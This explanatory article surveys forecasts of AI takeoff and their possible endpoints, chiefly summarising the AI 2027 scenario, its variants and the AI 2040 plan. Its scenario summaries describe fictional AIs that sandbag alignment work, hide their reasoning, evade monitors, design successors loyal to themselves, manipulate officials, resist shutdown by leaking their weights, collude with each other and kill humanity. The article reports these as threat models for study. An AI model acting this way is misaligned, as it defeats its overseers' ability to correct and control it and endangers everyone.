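# Scenario forecasts of AI takeoff and the range of possible endpoints

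## Takeoff, timelines and endpoints: the terms and the question

A scenario forecast of AI takeoff is a concrete, dated account of how artificial intelligence might progress from present systems to machines far more capable than people, and of the lasting state of the world that would follow. Researchers and policy analysts write these accounts partly because forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened before, and this transition has few useful precedents. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, pointed out in 2024 that nobody can count how many times humanity has come through a transition of this kind. Most scenarios end in one of a few lasting outcomes, such as machines holding power, a small group of people holding it through the machines, or people in general keeping it. Judging how likely each outcome is, and what evidence would help,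 is a separate problem from predicting when the transition might begin, though public debate about AI often treats the two as one.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard of a well-educated adult and tests ten cognitive domains with adapted psychometric tests, on which GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, lists eight definitions, including one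 that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

These differences greatly affect forecasts. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in the RAND report, asked two questions that sound nearly alike. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues again set their own bar, this time a higher one. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because experts without that limit could "solve" any problem by first building a superintelligence and then asking it.

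An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, puts the scale at years of AI progress within months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models. Once AI can do their job, a company can run many copies of it in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These copies help build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Part of this loop already exists. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, though this is the company's account of its own work.

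Whether the loop would run away is unsettled. Hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could each slow or stop it. The paper, co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, acknowledges this, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise treats an explosion as something the feedback might produce under certain conditions. Some writers use "intelligence explosion" more broadly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers decades of scientific and technological development in general, compressed into years or months.

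Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion would cause a fast takeoff. A takeoff could also come from larger models, new methods or big groups of cooperating AI systems, without feedback from AI improving AI research being the main cause.

### When, how fast, and where it ends

Genewein and colleagues open their report by asking whether AI progress will soon level off near human ability, whether change will come over months or decades, and where human society will end up. A timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts once it has begun. An endpoint is the long-lasting state of the world at the end of a scenario. A person can combine almost any view on one of these with almost any view on the others.

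A forecast date is clear only if it refers to a specific milestone, and "AGI" is not specific enough. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

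Forecasters also measure takeoff speed in different ways. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used world output, calling a takeoff gradual if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A forecaster who adopts a weaker definition of AGI can lengthen a takeoff on Bostrom's measure without changing any belief about events, because the measured period then starts earlier.

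The phrase "slow takeoff" has caused particular confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* notes that newcomers easily hear it as a claim that advanced AI is far off, when people who use it mostly mean that progress will be smooth. Smooth progress may well bring AGI sooner. If AI becomes useful in stages, the early stages speed up research and attract money, so for any given difficulty of building AGI, gradual progress gets there sooner than a sudden jump would. Someone can still consistently expect a gradual takeoff at a late date, for instance because they think every improvement in AI is hard to achieve.

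The speed of takeoff affects the outcome but does not determine it. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to solve the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. His argument depends on people using that time well, and they might not. Power might shift away from them so steadily that no single moment provokes resistance. A fast takeoff could also end well if AI turned out to be technically easy to control.

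### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, a scenario describes one concrete path, and a plan recommends one. They should be judged by different standards. A forecaster's probabilities should match how often such events occur, the events in a scenario should follow causally from one another, and a plan should be feasible and lead to a good outcome. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a dated path, but its ending is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is. A plan that ends well is likewise no evidence that such an ending is likely.

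Scenarios are useful for planning even when nobody trusts the probabilities, though planning with them does not show which future is coming. Sarma and colleagues compare them to military contingencies, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. Convergence Analysis recommends testing a strategy against several plausible futures, then forecasting the factors that its success turns out to depend on.

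Detail makes the problem worse, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a scenario has ten independent steps and that each has a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A scenario can be more likely false than true even when every step in it is very likely. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is about 35%. With twenty steps, it falls to about 12%. Steps that share a cause tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the whole scenario likelier than these figures, though never likelier than its least likely step. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid and persuasive, but can only lower its probability.

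The ending can be much more likely than any single path to it. In an invented example, if thirty mutually exclusive courses of events each have a 2% chance and all end with AI systems in control, that ending has a 60% chance, even though a critic could rightly call each course improbable. The total is the same whether the decisive system comes from California or Hangzhou, and whether it arrives in 2028 or 2036. To show that the ending is less likely, a critic has to find an unlikely condition that most of the paths depend on.

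Alvin Ånestrand, who writes on forecasting AI futures, described the resulting stalemate in a 2025 essay on scenario forecasting. People who see great danger describe a particular disaster, and people who see little danger describe a particular success, but either scenario is easy to refute. He proposed asking instead how many of all possible scenarios lead to good outcomes and how many to bad ones. The scenarios must also be weighted by probability, because a simple count favors whichever side lists more of them. Those probabilities need some basis, since adding up many small made-up ones produces a large total that is also made up.

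### Chance and ignorance

Ånestrand also separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and would remain however much a forecaster knew, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing facts that somebody could in principle find out. His example is AI that copies itself from server to server without human control. He gave a 70% probability that such systems would be spreading across the cloud before 2030, and thought this number mostly reflected the randomness of future events. His uncertainty about the consequences was epistemic, because he did not know how hard it would be for the copies to earn money or for people to shut them down. The copies might struggle to gain resources and barely affect the world, or they might number in the millions and do trillions of dollars of damage.

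The distinction is less clean than the example suggests, because the 70% must also depend on how easily such systems can support themselves. But it still matters a good deal for endpoints. If whether people can reliably control a system much cleverer than they are depends mainly on how such systems work, the answer is already fixed, though nobody knows it. A forecaster who gives control a 50% chance is then unsure whether nearly all takeoffs would go well or hardly any would, rather than expecting half of them to. The same unknown fact affects every path, which is also why the steps of a scenario are seldom independent in the way the ten-step calculation assumes.

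People can reduce ignorance through research but can only prepare for chance. For that reason, Ånestrand asks scenario writers to mark which parts of a story rest on evidence and which are guesses. Even the firmer parts, such as trends in chips, benchmark scores and the size of training runs, will stop holding at some point, though he does not claim to know when.

### From stable states to six endpoints

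The most useful question in Ånestrand's essay concerns what safety would consist of. If the world is to escape the major risks, it has to reach some stable state in which those risks stay low. Which states could do that? He offers four examples:

- The major powers agree never to build dangerously capable AI, monitor all significant data centres and punish breaches severely.
- Developers build superintelligence purely as a tool, without goals of its own, under oversight that stops anyone from using it to make weapons or other dangerous AI.
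- A single superintelligence follows human instructions, given through anything from one government to a worldwide democratic system, with protection against tampering and against authoritarian capture.
- Several superintelligences work in an economy somewhat like today's, and people remain in control of them through strong methods of verification.

He then asks people who think the risks are insignificant which such state they expect and whether it would come about by default. This is a fair question, but it assumes that very capable AI arrives or that somebody prevents it. Anyone who expects AI to stay an ordinary technology will reject that premise. The third state also covers more than one political outcome. Ånestrand allows that the instructions might come from "a shadow government", which is hard to reconcile with his safeguard against a few people seizing the future.

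"Low risk" is also a demanding condition. Convergence Analysis notes that a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A treaty with a small, constant chance of failing each year will therefore probably fail eventually. For a good state to last, its yearly risk has to keep falling.

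Ånestrand's examples are mainly endings people would want. Adding the unwanted endings gives six rough categories, which help compare sources that use different terms. No study has found that there are exactly six possible endpoints.

| Endpoint | Condition of the world | Does it need AI far beyond human ability? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems hold decisive control against human wishes, with or without human extinction | Usually assumed |
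| Rule by a small group | A few people, a company or a state hold decisive power through AI that obeys them | Not necessarily; a large lead over rivals might do |
| Gradual disempowerment | People have slowly lost influence as AI replaced them in the economy, culture and the state | No |
| Shared human control | Very capable AI exists, and many people or institutions jointly direct it | Yes, or close to it |
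| A lasting limit on AI | People could build much more capable AI and durably prevent it | No; the limit exists to prevent it |
| No takeoff | AI improves and spreads as earlier technologies did | No |

The GovAI paper lists the first two of these among the main dangers. According to InfoCom, it warns that very powerful systems could permanently escape human control, and that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seizing power. Ånestrand's essay describes another, similar state in which AI systems receive property and voting rights, regulation keeps them from killing people, and they then outnumber human voters and outcompete human workers.

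Much could still change under "no takeoff". Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years, even if the best systems never improved. They add that such trends may not hold. Sarma and colleagues say a longer stagnation is also possible, caused by a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, but they do not develop this scenario.

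Several of the six could be stages on the way to others. A small group that rules through AI might lose control of it, which would be an AI takeover, or might later share power. A limit on AI could hold for thirty years and then fail, leading to the outcome it was meant to prevent. Gradual disempowerment might leave people too weak to resist a later takeover. An ending therefore counts as an endpoint only if there is reason to think it would last. Arguments about lock-in, the fixing of some feature of the world for a very long time, are about whether it would. Another question is whether the world would move towards any of these conditions from many different starting points, which would make that condition what mathematicians call an attractor. "No takeoff" is the hardest of the six to recognise from inside, since a world where AI never takes off and one where it takes off in 2070 could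 look the same in 2050.

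## Written scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario forecast of AI takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving its developers. The story has two endings. If the committee keeps using the AI, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If the committee slows down, people survive and prosper, but ten to twenty executives and officials control the superintelligence.

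Kokotajlo wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players role-play a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They have since changed their dates.

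### From coding agents to the vote

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, because the company that automates more of this work pulls ahead. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier | Ability |
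|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but fails at simple long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches the best human experts at designing and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Outperforms the best human programmers, at lower cost |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Does most of the research, which would go half as fast without the human researchers |
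| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outperforms every human at AI research |

The multiplier rises more slowly than the amount of labour. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal, because experiments still need computing power and each extra programmer adds less than the last. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole about five times as fast.

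In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough chips run it. AI 2027 describes a possible method, in which an insider's credentials open about 25 servers, each server leaks about 4% of the file, and the theft takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. China's leading company, DeepCent, still has much less computing power than OpenBrain, but by August it is only two months behind. From then on, whenever someone proposes slowing down, others object that China would take the lead.

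Meanwhile, OpenBrain loses the ability to tell what its AI is thinking. Agent-3 no longer does all its reasoning in written English. It also passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which carry far more information than English but which people cannot read. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a few areas where researchers can check the answers, training cannot distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest, so it rewards both. Further training of this kind produces Agent-4, which is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. It values completing tasks and advancing AI, and it treats the company's rules as obstacles. It also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and its main monitor is the weaker Agent-3.

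Much of the story in AI 2027 depends on AI systems reasoning in a form that people can't read. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first systems to automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English. This would make misalignment much easier to notice, and the story would be more optimistic.

In September, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks (research on giving AI the intended goals). Noise should make a system worse at whatever it is trying to do, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing these tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and takeover, but such probes give false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the findings in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask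 the committee to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain adds quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't solve the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

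In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains power through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can, keeps alarming evidence away from the committee, and cites the Chinese threat whenever it needs more freedom to act. AI 2027 does not assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

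Life then gets better for more than two years. Factories turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028, people who lose their jobs receive generous incomes, and new medicines arrive every week. The United States and China also build enormous arsenals on the advice of their AI systems. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty, under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It officially serves both peoples but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that the remaining people are in its way and releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

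This is AI takeover with human extinction, although robots keep scans of the victims' brains. The takeover happens about two and a half years before the killing. In between, the world looks much like gradual disempowerment, with politicians and managers who still appear to do jobs that AI now does, except that a single AI system has planned the outcome.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their votes would switch one ending to the other. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies exchange thoughts, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers then isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same detailed questions about its research. The versions cannot coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4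 has learned how AI models work internally and has hidden this knowledge so that it can align the next AI to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

*AI 2027* then describes a series of replacement models. Safer-1 reasons in English, and researchers avoid training its reasoning to look good, because this would teach it to hide things. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without someone noticing. It is also much less useful than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 70. Researchers try many training methods on such models and read their reasoning to learn which goals each method produces. This work leads to Safer-2 in January 2028, which has the intended goals. Safer-2 helps them check Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer read. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April 2028. The "slowdown" therefore delays superintelligence by about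 four months compared with the race ending, where it arrives in December 2027.

Even in this ending, nobody knows at the decisive moment whether things are going well. AI systems have written most of the tests of Safer-4 and most of the argument that it is safe. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind to wait.

To make up for lost progress, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. In return, the leaders of those companies join the project. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve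 any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. All members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so none of them can secretly use it against the others.

This committee holds more power than any government in history, and few people know it. In March 2028, during the presidential campaign, Safer-3 is still the best model, and the committee's members argue over how much it should help the candidates. They agree to give both parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because they fear a whistleblower. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President, who is running for president, vaguely describes a group of national security experts, and he goes on to win easily.

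China's AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its makers. It and Safer-4 agree to divide the resources of outer space, with Safer-4 getting most of them. As in the race ending, the public hears of a peace treaty, and both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. Around 2030, AI helps a bloodless coup topple the Chinese government. Most countries then join a US-controlled world government that uses the United Nations name.

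The summary on the AI 2027 website labels the slowdown ending a committee takeover, which puts it under rule by a small group, at least at first. An appendix on who rules the future argues that the committee cannot hold all the real power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone, because people will eventually understand the situation and demand control. Some members might prefer to share power, and if the committee split, Congress could side with one faction and gain real influence. Other members might enjoy ruling, or fear that a more open government would uncover crimes they committed while gaining power. They would also have a superintelligence to tell them which coup was nearly certain to succeed. According to the appendix, lasting rule by a small group and shared human control are both plausible, and the struggle would probably be over, out of public view, before the end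 of 2028. The story stops without settling which outcome follows.

Both endings of AI 2027 include a robot boom, a basic income, cures for most diseases, and a treaty that puts Consensus-1 in charge of keeping the peace, so a citizen in 2029 would have great difficulty telling which ending she was living in.

### Why there are only two endings

The vote decides so much because AI 2027 gives one company a clear lead, partly to avoid singling out a real firm, and places the other American companies three to nine months behind. Ten people can therefore decide for the whole world. If four companies were level, one company's decision to slow down would change little, and no single committee could expect to control every superintelligence.

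The two-month gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent rules out a lasting limit on AI. In December 2027, diplomats in the slowdown ending discuss a complete pause, a joint international project and a regulator modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Neither government trusts the other to comply, and they do nothing.

Speed matters just as much. Only nine months pass between Agent-3's mastery of coding in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. That is enough time for the public to protest and Congress to issue subpoenas, but hardly enough to pass and enforce a law. AI 2027 says that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so that year's progress could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. Five years would include at least one presidential election and give trailing companies many chances to catch up. A reader who expects the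 slower pace has no particular reason to expect either ending.

AI 2027 leaves out the possibility of no takeoff because, in its scenario, AI research keeps producing advances as AI takes it over. It bases its forecast through 2026 largely on existing trends and acknowledges that the rest is much less certain.

The outcome in *AI 2027* depends on both the vote and whether OpenBrain manages to give its AI the intended goals. These make four combinations, and the most misleading omission is that the scenario describes only two: OpenBrain races and its AI is misaligned, or it slows down and alignment succeeds. OpenBrain could also slow down and still fail at alignment, since *AI 2027* acknowledges that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Or it could race and find that its AI was well behaved all along. The authors report that most people they have talked to at leading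 AI companies expect roughly this outcome. Whoever gives OpenBrain's AI its orders would then be in control, so racing would lead to rule by a small group even without a slowdown. Readers who treat the two endings as a comparison of racing with slowing down therefore credit the vote with the effects of successful alignment.

### One man in control, and several AIs

The AI Futures Project has since published variations that relax some of these assumptions. In one published in October 2025, OpenBrain's chief executive becomes ruler of the world. By July 2027 he can see that superintelligence is close, while the government still regards AI as an important but fairly normal technology. He expects officials to change their view soon and worries that they will nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. He wants a good future for everyone and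 also likes being in charge.

In an appendix on power grabs, *AI 2027* describes several ways an executive could take control. He might secretly train the AI to be loyal to him and to pass this loyalty on to every later model. The loyal AI would spread through companies, ministries and the army, and would give his rivals subtly bad advice. Alternatively, if the AI's rules tell it to obey the chief executive, he could use that position to order it to make its successor loyal to him, which might be legal. Unlike past dictators, he would not need to keep generals or police chiefs on his side once in power, because AI could do their work.

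The same appendix says a power grab is far from inevitable. Developers who can align an AI to one person can probably also train it to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with secret attempts to change the goals of later models. But somebody has to insist on these safeguards while there is still time.

Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. The overall chance is therefore lower, and for someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 40%, it would be 1.2% to 12%. The assumption that AI does not take over fits the plot, in which the executive can rule through AI only if alignment succeeds, and can do so secretly only if others cannot detect the AI's loyalty to him. The ending is the narrowest form of rule by a small group, so it adds no new endpoint. But it shows that solving alignment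 can make this outcome more likely, because a dictator needs AI that reliably obeys him.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, changes more of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, but keeps the dates the same.

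Competition pushes companies to release powerful AI early. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The accident makes the public and the government take the danger seriously before the critical month. Agent-4, expecting a shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together. After the President orders Agent-4 shut down, it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. By late November, it has some control over several countries' weapons and has helped terrorist groups start making dangerous viruses.

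The two misaligned AIs still give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they know the Americans, who have more computing power, will soon be too far ahead to catch. In December they offer a deal to Elara-3, the well-aligned American AI. DeepCent's AI would get half of outer space, Agent-4 would get a quarter, and Elara-3 would manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies, while humans would keep the Earth. The misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, so the deal gives them more than they could expect to win by fighting. But Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain share to a gamble on everything. The White House agrees. To enforce the treaty, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, until they have made enough chips that can run only the new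 AI that will enforce it.

This ending does not fit any one of the six endpoints. It is a partition in which people govern the Earth and a quarter of space under American leadership, while AI systems with alien goals permanently hold the other three quarters of space. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a milder version, in which DeepCent-2 receives a share. A partition is possible only if several powerful AIs exist at once and none can win easily. It would be very hard to undo, because in both stories the AI that enforces the deal is meant to keep to its terms, and *AI 2027* adds that these terms take priority over any later human order.

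Kokotajlo says the scenario feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic to him, though similar treaties come up quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. Veld also says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is part of why Elaris succeeds. He expects much the same story if it begins in 2030 or 2035, because its course depends more on how fast takeoff is than on when it starts.

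### AI 2040: a plan written as a story

In July 2026 the team turned from forecasting to planning with AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes what its authors think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. They call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down until the world is ready.

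AI 2040 covers the years from 2027 to 2040 in 90 pages. AI becomes a major issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates make increasingly dramatic proposals. The two governments then agree to limit both AI progress and robot production, and each checks that the other complies. In the scenario's economic model, world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. A "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gains, so the average person also becomes about 200 times richer. In the epilogue, people leave many of the hardest remaining questions to AI.

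*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the plan, describes the plan's central claim: voluntary promises by AI companies will not be enough, and if superintelligence is close, governments need a treaty on computing power. Such a treaty depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating, and *AI 2027* had already compared the main ways of doing this. Spies can look for large training runs, but a country can hide them. Inspectors can check that chips are switched off, which is simple and reliable but very expensive. Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips can report what the chips are doing while useful work continues. Lie detectors might one day help, if politicians agree to take the tests.

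Both sides would assume that the other had hidden some chips. Under a total shutdown, a hidden data centre with 5% of the former computing power could do research about 5% as fast as before. Nobody else would be doing research, so even at that pace the side that was better at hiding chips would gain an advantage over time. If large monitored data centres keep working under agreed limits, it is hard for small secret ones to catch up. This is a strong reason to slow AI development rather than stop it.

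*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other options, which Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists as Plans B, C, D and S. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the document presents all five plans to the 2028 presidential candidates. Plan C assumes that developers have much less time to spare than under Plan A. Plan S is a shutdown, and in one version governments would dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. If that held, it would be a lasting limit on AI, whereas Plan A's limit has an end date and is meant to lead to shared human control of superintelligence.

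The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a late July interview with Kokotajlo. He also estimated a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe even if the world follows the plan. Together, these estimates give about a 4% to 17% chance that the world both carries out something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. Other paths could also end well. The 15% estimate shows how dangerous the authors think superintelligence is, even under the plan they prefer and with ten more years to prepare.

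### Objections to the stories and to Plan A's politics

*AI 2027* acknowledges that people cannot work out what an AI smarter than they are would do, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The comparison also explains why it is still confident about the race ending, since a spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. By the same reasoning, the treaty, robot factories and biological weapons in the scenario illustrate an AI victory but are not evidence for it. The case for that ending rests on two earlier claims, that Agent-4 has the wrong goals and that people give it great power anyway.

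The slowdown ending has a different weakness, which is that it relies heavily on luck. It was written second, from the same branch point, to show a more hopeful outcome, and a story written to reach a chosen outcome tends to need some luck. The copies of Agent-4 give inconsistent answers when researchers question them, a new training method works within about two months, and enough committee members turn out to be decent. AI 2027 concedes most of this. It calls the ending a best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck and hard work, and says this is not a recommendation. Kokotajlo has since admitted another flaw, that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people shut it down.

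They defend the method by arguing that vague claims never expose such problems. Writing out each step made them notice questions they had missed, and a dated prediction lets others judge later who was right. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Veld's scenario supports their defence. It starts from a specific weakness in *AI 2027*, which nobody could have found in a general warning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and works out what follows if Agent-4 fights back.

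Detail can also put readers off. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wondered who such documents are for, since politicians neither know nor care about some of the ideas in them and may find much of the rest too strange. This matters more for a plan than for a forecast, which can be right even if nobody believes it, because Plan A can happen only if two governments come to believe something close to it.

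The most substantial criticism of Plan A comes from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who otherwise admired the plan. He argued that it assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. They would have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy and China policy are the same problem. Most politicians see the two policies as separate subjects, and superintelligence sounds absurd to them. Even China, the largest foreign challenge the United States faces, does not dominate its foreign policy today.

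The same reader thought the plan overlooks the most likely political response, which is for the government to take over the AI companies. The Defense Production Act gives it the legal authority to do so. AI companies are unpopular, and the simplest proposal tends to win when candidates compete to sound tough. The United States once banned alcohol, so drastic measures are possible. He argued that a government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed in dangerous superintelligence, and that if it did, it would not leave the technology in private hands.

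The dilemma is less strict than it seems, because governments have options between private ownership and full seizure. The team had already imagined one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the President merges the leading companies under a shared committee. Nationalisation could also make a treaty easier to verify, since inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. The objection is a bigger problem for the plan's ending than for its treaty. If an American president seizes the companies in order to negotiate with China, a few officials will control the most powerful AI in the country for ten years, which fits poorly with Plan A's goal of shared human control.

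The authors respond to doubts about realism by saying that they are recommending a course of action. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander likewise calls the plan a wish list and a positive vision. This is a fair answer to people who fault the plan as a prediction, but a weaker one to people who doubt that politicians could carry it out. The authors' own odds of 5–20% suggest that they share some of this doubt.

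In the thread *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one technical reader asked whether a secret project might discover a much more efficient, brain-like design and reach superintelligence with few chips. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power have been rare, and that nobody had given a reason to expect them to become much more common under Plan A. But past rarity is weaker evidence than usual here, because the plan lasts ten years and researchers would have more capable AI to help them than any earlier generation did.

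The last step of the plan in *AI 2040*, handing difficult problems to AI, may be its least secure. In an Alignment Forum discussion, one of the authors wrote that people should mostly be doing this by 2040, and that the AI might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these problems. He agreed that making AI this good at philosophy could be very hard and might not happen by default, and he wished the team had thought about it more carefully. After that handoff, shared human control would last only as long as the AI kept reaching conclusions that people would accept on reflection.

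### What a written scenario can show

A written scenario can show how an outcome could happen without any plainly absurd step. Before *AI 2027*, a sceptic could reasonably ask how a computer program could defeat humanity. In the race ending, people voluntarily hand power to the AI because it is useful and a rival is close behind. This is one answer to the sceptic, who now has to say which step would fail.

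Scenarios also help readers identify branch points, particularly when several scenarios share a beginning. In the AI Futures Project's stories, the outcome depends on whether the leading company has close competitors, whether the AI resists shutdown, whether alignment succeeds, and whether one person can secretly command the AI. These branch points are more useful than the endings because people can study them and sometimes change them.

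Such stories cannot show how probable an ending is, even if their authors choose the most plausible next step every time. Suppose that events can go three ways, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first always leads to AI takeover, and the other two always lead to human control. An author who follows the most likely step will write a story about AI takeover, although human control has a 60% chance. With other numbers, the same method could make the future look too safe.

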